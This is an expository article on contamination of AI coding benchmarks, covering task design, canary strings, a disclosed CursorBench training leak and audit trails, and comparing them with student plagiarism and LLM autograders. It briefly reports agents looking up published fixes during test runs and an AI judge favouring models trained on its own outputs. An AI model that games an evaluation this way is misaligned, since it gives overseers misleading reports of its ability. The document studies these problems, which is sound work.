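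### Tasks written from scratch

DeepSWE also uses original tasks, but they are public. The company Datacurve wrote 113 of them for 91 active open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, according to Epoch AI. Its hand-written tests check what a program does instead of requiring a particular implementation.

Writing tasks from scratch doesn't protect against contamination once the benchmark is public. MaxxBench could modify DeepSWE's tasks because they were available, and anyone who wanted to train a model on them had the same access.

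Original tasks also take a long time to create. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task for FrontierCode, a similar benchmark, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. At that rate, 113 tasks would take one person over two years of full-time work.

A public benchmark can stop distinguishing between models within months. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE in early October 2026. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores spanned almost 35 points, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash last at 32.5%.

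DeepSeek's model had also lost 13 points when MaxxBench changed the DeepSWE tasks, so it may have fitted DeepSWE more closely than the other models did. But ExpertCrowd-SWE also differs from DeepSWE in that it gives partial credit, lets each model use its own kind of tools, and includes only tasks that current leading models found difficult.

### A steady supply of new tasks

Another approach is to replace the tasks faster than models can learn them. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the construction of SWE-bench so that they could keep adding recent tasks:

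1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. Simple filters, such as requiring new or changed tests, left about 153,400.
2. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. If the installation failed, the model read the error messages and tried again. This produced at least one working task for 31% of the repositories.
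3. The system ran the tests before and after the human fix, as SWE-bench does.
4. A second model rated each task's clarity, difficulty and tests. It had learned from the ratings that human reviewers gave when OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified.

The result was 21,336 tasks, and a later version, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), has 32,079 in 20 programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues selected 294 tasks for their leaderboard. They run every model themselves five times with the same agent software, and mark any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. Because training ends before release, this rule can mark a result even if all its tasks appeared after training ended.

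Automation lowers the quality of the tasks because nobody reads all of them. A model rates them instead, but comparing it with a baseline that always chooses the more common label shows that it is a weak substitute for human reviewers.

| What the model rated | Its accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the more common label |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the issue | 79% | 80% |
| Fairness of the tests | 67% | 56% |
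| Difficulty | 81% | 76% |

The model was no more accurate than a reviewer who gave every issue the same label. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from their descriptions, which lowers every model's score.

New tasks can still reveal something that old ones don't. On SWE-bench Verified, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of tasks and the December 2024 version solved 35.2%. On tasks from March and April 2025, the newer version solved 21.3% and the older one 21.9%. Harder tasks could explain why both scores fell, but would not easily explain why the newer version lost its lead. With so few new tasks, the lost lead could be luck.

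LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming problems with known dates, and a related benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, uses contests. On HumanEval+, several techniques for making AI-written code cleaner or safer seemed to make it less correct, by up to 9.94 percentage points. Kadam checked this surprising result on LiveCodeBench Pro, using contests held after the models' training ended, and found that none of the techniques had a clear effect on correctness. Kadam thinks much of the apparent loss was specific to HumanEval+, which models have probably seen. If so, contamination can distort conclusions about methods as well as models. For example, a model that has memorised a solution may do worse when told to write it differently.

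When the tasks change, scores from different months are no longer comparable. Terminal-Bench deals with this through its version numbers. A change in the first number, as from 3 to 4, means the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed and everyone must run their models again. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so old answers just need regrading. A change in the third leaves old scores valid. But rerunning old models costs money, and companies may have withdrawn some of them.

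### Canary strings, passwords and memorisation screens

Owners can also mark or lock the files they publish. To mark them, an owner puts a canary string, which is a unique piece of random text, in every file. A company that wants to avoid training on the benchmark can search its training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files or on a copy of the string.

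A model that doesn't reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the tasks. A company could delete the string and keep the tasks, or collect the original pull requests from GitHub, which never contained it. A model's memory of a canary is also a poor guide to how well it remembers the tasks around it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a small amount of text placed very late in training can leave a stronger trace than a much larger amount placed earlier. Adding more canaries can also make a model memorise more.

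A password on the archive stops web crawlers from reading the tasks. But the owner has to give researchers the password, and anyone who unpacks the files can post them elsewhere. Both measures are easy, so they are worth taking, but they mainly protect against accidents.

After a model has been tested, a memorisation screen flags tasks on which the model's answer resembles the published solution too closely. An evaluator can then leave those tasks out and calculate a second score. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version.

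It is fairer to drop a task for every model as soon as one model appears to have memorised it. If each model loses only the tasks it has memorised, the models take different tests, and the dropped tasks may have been easier than average. Dropping tasks for every model may leave a small set, which can still contain undetected memorised tasks. Researchers can also disguise the tasks, as SchrodingerRepo does by renaming a project's files and functions.

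The following table compares the designs.

| Design | Who can verify the results | Who could have learned the tasks | Useful life | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release (SWE-bench Verified) | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone who trains a model after release, or earlier if the fixes were already public | About 18 months | Reviewing tasks |
| Public, held-out and commercial sets (SWE-bench Pro) | Anyone for the public set; only the owner for the others | Anyone for the public set; for the others, mainly companies whose models take the test | Longer for the private sets | Buying code and reviewing tasks |
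| Mostly private (ExpertCrowd-SWE) | Anyone for 24 tasks; the owner for 76 | Few people, until the private tasks leak | Probably years if the owner replaces tasks | Experts' time |
| Original but public (DeepSWE) | Anyone | Anyone who trains a model after release | Possibly only months | Experts' time |
| Continual new tasks (SWE-rebench) | Anyone, once the tasks are out | Companies that train later models | Until the next models' training | Repeated runs and lower task quality |
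| Canary strings and passwords | Anyone who gets the files | Companies that ignore or miss the protection | Slightly longer than without them | Almost nothing |
| Memorisation screens | Anyone with the tasks and the models' answers | Models that the screen missed | Extends the life of an old benchmark | Fewer usable tasks |

These designs work well together. An owner could write original tasks, release a random quarter of them, keep the rest private for a year or two, then publish them and start again with new tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan something similar, adding new tasks in stages and regularly retiring the public ones.

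### A private benchmark in the training data

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a benchmark called CursorBench. Epoch AI describes it as an internal suite of tasks from real sessions in the editor. Cursor's engineers record the questions they asked a model and the pull requests they submitted, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). The code is private and Cursor refreshes the tasks every two or three months, so the benchmark should be well protected.

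In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase "was accidentally included in training" and that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor did not know how large the advantage was. It left the score out, removed the data for future models, and began a larger update of the benchmark.

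If the snapshot was newer than some of the tasks, it contained their solutions. Otherwise, it would still have made Grok 4.5 familiar with the code, which may add several points to a score, judging by the experiments that renamed parts of SWE-bench's repositories. The footnote doesn't make clear which was the case.

CursorBench was hidden from outsiders, but not from the company that was training the model. When the same company owns the benchmark and builds the model, benchmark data can easily end up in the training data. Outsiders had neither the tasks nor the training data, so they could hardly have found the problem if Cursor had not noticed and disclosed it. Cursor has since reported a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on a newer version, CursorBench 4.1, but readers have to trust its statement that the benchmark data are no longer in the training data.

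Agents have also looked up published answers during tests. Cursor said the score of one of its own models therefore "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes".

Private tests can also leak through their scores. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) contrasts leaderboards, where everyone sees each score before making the next attempt, with competitions where all teams submit at once, so nobody can use the others' results. The Ladder would reduce this leak.

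An owner should also publish how many versions each company has tested. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and published only the strongest. Even if the versions had been equally good, the best of 27 scores would have been too high.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule for public and private benchmarks alike: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The following information should accompany every score:

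- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
- which names and other details the tests require without saying so
- what the owner did to prevent leaks
- how uncertain the score still is
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish coding scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and settings they used. The audit trail should include these details too.

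After auditing SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI announced how many tasks were flawed but, as Ganhotra notes, did not publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could remove the flawed tasks and recalculate old scores, as readers of Du and colleagues' paper can do for CooperBench.

Companies disclose even less about their private benchmarks. Ganhotra's example is OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no details of what the benchmark contains or how it was checked. A gain of 4.6 points could easily be luck on 100 tasks but is unlikely to be luck on 2,000. Readers can't tell which case is closer, though OpenAI could publish the number of tasks without revealing what they are.

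Most of an audit trail is safe to publish even when the tasks are secret. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answers, private and publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT's owner, for example, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

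The rule's weakness is that the owner of a private benchmark writes its own trail. Readers couldn't tell a false or careless statement about leaks from a true one. The owner may also have other interests. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, both supplies training data to AI developers and ranks their models. An independent auditor who could see the tasks under a confidentiality agreement would help, particularly if the auditor chose which tasks to inspect and published the number of faults.

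### What autograding researchers could borrow

Autograding researchers withhold data mostly to protect students and reuse assignments, rather than to stop models from learning it. But they also need outsiders to be able to check results on data they can't simply post online, so several of the same designs could work for them.

The simplest way is to share data under an agreement. A university could give another research team its students' programs and grades on condition that the team keeps them secure, uses them only to compare grading tools, and deletes them afterwards. That team could then reproduce the original result and try its own tool on the same programs. But each agreement takes time to negotiate, and students or an ethics board may still have to approve it.

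Instructors could also release assignments once they stop using them, when no later class can copy the answers. But now that AI models grade programs, a model may have learned the human grades in a public dataset like Menagerie, from King's College, during training. For the next such dataset, a university could release half of the graded programs and keep the rest to test future graders.

If the programs have to stay private, the tool can go to the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition this way. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that the companies never see, then publishes the results. A university could do the same for autograders:

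1. A developer packages the tool so that it runs on the university's computers without internet access.
2. The university runs it on its students' programs, with the same tests for every tool.
3. It compares the tool's grades with those of several human graders.
4. It publishes how many correct programs the tool accepted and how many faulty ones it rejected, but none of the programs.

These counts would show whether a tool reached 90% agreement by grading well or just because most of the class's programs were correct. The university would need to limit how often each developer can submit, to keep developers from tuning their tools to its data. Publishing a few dozen programs, with the students' permission, would also help by showing developers what kind of work their tools will have to grade.

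This would not suit an AI grader that sends programs to a company's servers, because the grader needs internet access and would send the students' work to that company. Such a grader would need a model that the university can run itself. Someone would also have to pay the staff who run the comparisons. NIST can do this as a government institute, but a single computer science department would probably need outside funding or a group of universities to share the work.

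## Where grading a student differs from measuring a model

Universities could borrow these designs from AI benchmarks, but people more often reason in the other direction, from students to models. OpenAI's comparison of contamination to seeing an exam in advance is one example. The argument behind such comparisons goes roughly like this:

1. Tests grade a student's program and a model's program in the same way.
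2. Students and models may both have seen the tests or solutions beforehand.
3. Seeing them can raise a solver's score without making the solver better at programming.
4. Therefore, the safeguards that protect grades in a course will also protect benchmark scores.

The first three statements are true. But the conclusion follows only if exposure happens in similar ways and does similar harm in both settings, and that is only partly true.

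### Copying last year's solutions

An assignment reused every year is the closest classroom equivalent of a public benchmark. Former students have solutions, and some put theirs on GitHub. Pierce and Zilles, in *Investigating Student Plagiarism Patterns and Correlations to Grades*, studied four assignments that a data structures course had reused almost unchanged for six semesters. Their software searched the work of 2,409 students for similar programs. Pierce then inspected the suspicious pairs and counted those in which copying seemed at least 75% likely. Of the groups of copied programs, 57% included students from different semesters.

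Students who copied an assignment scored 1 to 8 points higher on it, out of 100, than those who didn't. Their average scores were still only 78 to 90, probably because many had copied from someone who had made mistakes. A model that remembers a benchmark's reference solution doesn't have this problem, because the benchmark's makers have checked that the solution passes every test.

The students who copied also got lower grades in the course overall. If they were weaker to begin with, they would have scored below average without copying, so copying gained them more than the 1 to 8 points. But copying may also have left them worse prepared for the exams.

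Pierce and Zilles did not find that copying increased as the assignments got older, and instructors can reduce copying. Mason, Gavrilovska and Joyner (2019), in *Collaboration Versus Cheating*, describe an online master's course at Georgia Tech that reuses two large projects because rewriting the automatic tests takes too much work. In spring 2017, their similarity check flagged between 8% and 12% of submissions to the four parts of the first project. That summer they added a short quiz on what counts as cheating, and in the next four semesters the share never exceeded 5.3% for any part. Some students may only have become better at hiding what they copied. Such a quiz would not help with a model, because a model doesn't choose its training data.

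*Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* (Chen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) offers a good way to estimate how much outside help adds to a score. The study followed 983 students in an introductory Python course over two semesters. In the week before each supervised exam, students took an unsupervised quiz with almost the same structure. They scored about 5 points higher on the first quiz than on the first exam, and typically about 10 points higher on later quizzes than on the matching exams. Notes and calmer surroundings at home could explain part of the gap, although the extra days of study before the exam should have narrowed it.

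The gap was larger in spring 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. Suspicious homework answers also began to look less like those on answer-sharing sites such as Chegg and more like ChatGPT's. A student with an AI model doesn't need last year's solutions, so writing new assignments prevents less copying than it used to.

Most of this copying is closer to an AI agent looking up a fix during a run than to contamination. A student who pastes in a solution needn't remember any of it, so a supervised exam without internet access removes the advantage. A sealed container likewise stops an agent from looking up a fix, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. While a student may remember parts of a few old solutions, a model may have trained on millions of repositories, and at least one can reproduce nearly all of HumanEval from memory.

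Detecting copying and detecting memorisation are more alike. *Dodona* (2022), which describes a platform for programming courses, notes that the first few assignments need only a few lines of code, so two similar answers don't prove that anyone copied. Song's test for memorisation had the same weakness on the two-line Django fixes.

### What exposure does to learning

Copying can harm a student even if it never affects a grade. Chen and colleagues compared the final exam scores of students who had done equally well on the first exam. For every additional 10% of homework answers that showed signs of copying, students scored 4.7 points lower in autumn 2022 and 3.6 points lower in spring 2023. The difference between the semesters could be due to chance. Copying may not have caused all of the loss, since students who fall behind for other reasons may also copy more.

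An instructor who prevents copying protects both the accuracy of the grade and the student's learning. But a model gets better at programming partly by training on solved problems, so when those problems come from a benchmark, the harm is to the measurement. A developer who removes the benchmark from the training data keeps the score accurate but gives up a little useful material.

Students can also prepare in ways that would spoil a benchmark. An instructor may hand out old exams with solutions, because a course has a limited syllabus and the students are supposed to master it. If the course aims to teach students to write a linked list, a student who has practised until they can write one from memory has met that aim. But Django's username bug has already been fixed, so having a model fix it again matters only as a sample of the work the model might do elsewhere.

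Researchers often forget this difference when they evaluate teaching tools, and treat students rather like models on a benchmark. *Exploring the Role of Automated Feedback in Programming Education* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and found that most emphasised short-term gains in performance, with little attention to long-term results.

### One student and many copies of a model

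An error in a benchmark score matters more than the same error in a student's grade, because a grade describes one person, while a benchmark score supports claims about every copy of a model and about tasks that nobody has tried yet. Almost two thirds of the students Pierce and Zilles identified had copied only one of the four assignments. If that assignment counts for 5% of the course, a gain of 8 points on it raises the final mark by 0.4 points. A benchmark score that is 8 points too high can mislead everyone who uses it to choose a model.

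Faulty tests often do more harm when grading students than when comparing models. If a hidden requirement makes every model fail a task, all their scores fall equally and the ranking stays the same. But a student who fails a course by one mark because of such a test may have to repeat the course.

Evaluators can also run a model many times. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), researchers gave each model the same ten homework assignments five times. A student who tries an assignment again has already learned from the first attempt, so the second result measures something different.

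Repeated runs reduce only some kinds of error. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has a 50% chance of solving each one. The standard error of its score is five points for one run and about 2.2 points for the average of five. But if the model always solves half of all such tasks and never solves the others, every run gives the same score, and the standard error from the choice of tasks is still five points. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of contamination either, since a model that has memorised a solution can write it every time.

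Researchers can run better experiments on models than instructors can on students. They can run a model on a task and then on a disguised version, and the model will have no memory of the first run. Instructors who want to know whether a student remembers an old assignment can't do this, because the student would remember the first version. They could randomly give half the class a disguised version, but that would measure the average effect on the class, not the effect on any one student.

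### Fair notice and appeal

Students have a right to know the rules in advance and to challenge a grade or an accusation. Mason and colleagues could not report a student to the university just because software had found two similar programs. They reviewed each case by hand and arranged a video meeting with the student and at least two staff members. They formally referred the case if the student denied copying or ignored the meeting request. They estimate that each case took more than five hours.

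Evidence that is good enough for research may be too weak to justify accusing a student. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of copying such as comments and advanced syntax that the Python course had not taught. They estimate that about 10% of the homework answers with such signs were the students' own work. This error rate is acceptable for comparing two semesters, but if an instructor penalised 100 students on this evidence, about ten would be innocent. Chen and colleagues warn against using the signs to judge individuals.

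The owner of a benchmark can be less careful than someone grading a student. At the same error rate, dropping 100 suspicious tasks would discard about ten good ones, which makes scores less precise but punishes nobody. A developer may still fairly complain if the owner publicly accuses it of training on the test, or drops tasks for only one model.

AI graders make appeals more important. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that instructors tell students when they use AI to grade, keep an audit trail for contested scores, and never let a model alone decide the final grade in a high-stakes course. This audit trail would help a student get a wrong grade corrected, whereas Ganhotra's audit trail for benchmarks would help readers judge a published score.

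### Who gains from exposure

A student who copies may get a higher mark, but risks a penalty and probably learns less. The instructor, who chooses the tests and records the mark, has little reason to want it inflated.

A model's developer gains the most from a high score, which can attract customers and investors. The developer also has more control over that score than any student has over a grade. It chooses the training data, which could include the benchmark's problems. It also decides which scores to publish, and often runs the benchmark itself.

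This doesn't mean that developers usually cheat. Exposure can be accidental, and Cursor left out a score that it knew its training data had affected. But outsiders can seldom check for exposure. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) says that companies keep training data secret now that the best models are commercial products. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), the evaluators could not rule out contamination because the developer's training data were not public, so they had to look for indirect evidence.

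A course can get most of the protection it needs by hiding tests from students and supervising exams. Hiding a benchmark's tests from the model during a run does not guard against the developer, who has the strongest motive to raise the score. Someone independent of the developer also has to hold the tests, run the model or inspect the training data.

### The model in the grading tool's place

Autograder developers, like model developers, usually test their own systems and report the results. This makes the autograder a better counterpart to the model than the student is.

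| | Autograder | AI model on a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A student's program | A programming task |
| Output | A grade | A program |
| Standard for judging the output | Usually human grades | Tests |
| Who often reports the result | The tool's developer | The model's developer |
| Effect of withholding the data | Nobody else can try another tool on the same programs | Nobody else can try another model on the same tasks |

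Withheld data block comparison in both fields. Released data have different effects, depending on how the grading tool works.

Unit tests don't learn, so publishing data does not by itself change their results. If someone published the `median` program that drops duplicates, along with its human grade, the program would still pass seven of the eight tests. Results could change if the developer tuned the autograder to the published programs or if students hard-coded published tests.

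If the grader is a language model, its developer may train the next version on the published programs and grades, perhaps without noticing. The model might then repeat the grades it learned, so it would agree closely with the human graders on those programs but might still grade next year's class badly.

### How well language models grade

Four recent studies tested language models as graders on large collections of student work. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) used short answers from an introductory programming course. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used two computer science exams that two people had graded independently. The other two studies are not about programming. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues,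 2026) used psychology coursework, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used essays from two public collections.

| Study | Student work | Models | Agreement with human grades | Contamination check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukiewicz | 6,081 programming answers | 18 | Intraclass correlation of 0.20 to 0.47 | None described in the methods |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Exams by 570 and 1,038 students | 24 | Best average error on the first exam: 1.64 marks out of 35 | None described in the methods |
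| Corsi and colleagues | 761 psychology assignments from three universities | 3 | Best weighted kappa at each university: 0.35 to 0.62 | None described in the methods |
| Sunkavalli | 2,377 essays | 12 | Correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 | Found no sign of contamination |

All three agreement measures equal 1 for a perfect match, but they are not interchangeable. Two of Sunkavalli's graders could correlate equally well with human scores and still differ by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

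The results vary widely even within computing. In Jukiewicz's study, every model graded more strictly than the teachers. The teachers' average grade was 0.73 out of 1, while the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. Most models' grades agreed closely with the most common grade among all 18 models. The teachers may have been lenient, or the models may have made the same mistakes. A second human grade for each answer would have helped to settle this.

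Habibullah and colleagues had grades from two people, which differed by 2.61 marks on average on the first exam. The best model was 1.64 marks away from the average of the two. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two graders cancels some of their errors, but the model also did better than a human grader in a fairer test that compared it with each person separately.

A few words in the prompt could ruin this performance. When the researchers told models to grade harshly and never to give partial credit for a task that does not run correctly, 14 of the 17 models with downloadable weights became unusable on the first exam, and three of them gave almost every student zero. None of the seven commercial models failed this badly under that instruction.

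Corsi and colleagues found that results from one university may not hold at another. The models' combined marks were off by 3.1 points more at Manchester Metropolitan University than at Cambridge. The different mix of strong and weak work explained only 0.4 points of this gap. Adjusting one university's published result for the mix of grades, as in the earlier example of two autograding tools, would therefore still have predicted the other's result badly.

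Changing the grading model can also change the grades. When Sunkavalli replaced one version with a newer one from the same family, scores shifted by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A university that made such a change between two years might think its students had become better or worse. With the same unit tests, identical programs would normally get identical grades in both years.

### What happens when the grades become public

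Sunkavalli had the most reason to check for contamination, because both essay collections were already public. Sunkavalli gave a model the first 150 words of an essay and compared the model's continuation with the original. This check flagged none of the 22 cases tested. Like OpenAI's probes, it can't rule out contamination, and it did not test whether the model remembered the essay's score.

The other three studies used coursework and exams from particular universities, so the models are unlikely to have seen the human grades. Corsi and colleagues and Habibullah and colleagues have both released their data, which lets others compare graders on the same work. But developers can also train on it, so later models may have seen the grades.

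Habibullah and colleagues' training experiment gives an idea of how much a later model could gain. They trained five small models on human grades from one exam or the other, then tested them on students whose work they had left out of training. The table shows the average error in marks.

| Training | First exam (35 marks) | Second exam (about 65 marks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Grades from the other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
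| Grades from the same exam | 1.90 | 3.54 |

Training on a different exam made the models better graders in general. Training on the same exam reduced the error by a further 1.7 or 1.8 marks, although the training data included none of the students used for testing. The models had presumably learned how people graded those particular questions. The two training sets differed in size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because training on the same exam worked better whichever exam was used for testing.

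A future model trained on the released exams could have a similar advantage on them, but not on exams from another course. The advantage would probably be smaller for a stronger model, which has less room to improve, and larger for a model that had memorised individual students' grades.

AI models now grade the answers on some AI benchmarks, so both the solver and the grader may be contaminated. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the projects, and its total marks are within 10% of those given by humans. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a further problem, in which an AI judge favours models trained on text generated by the judge itself or a related model.

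Adding graders from other companies may help less than hoped. Corsi and colleagues tested three models from different companies, and all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. A benchmark that relies on AI graders therefore still needs people to mark a sample of the work, and their marks should stay out of the graders' training data.
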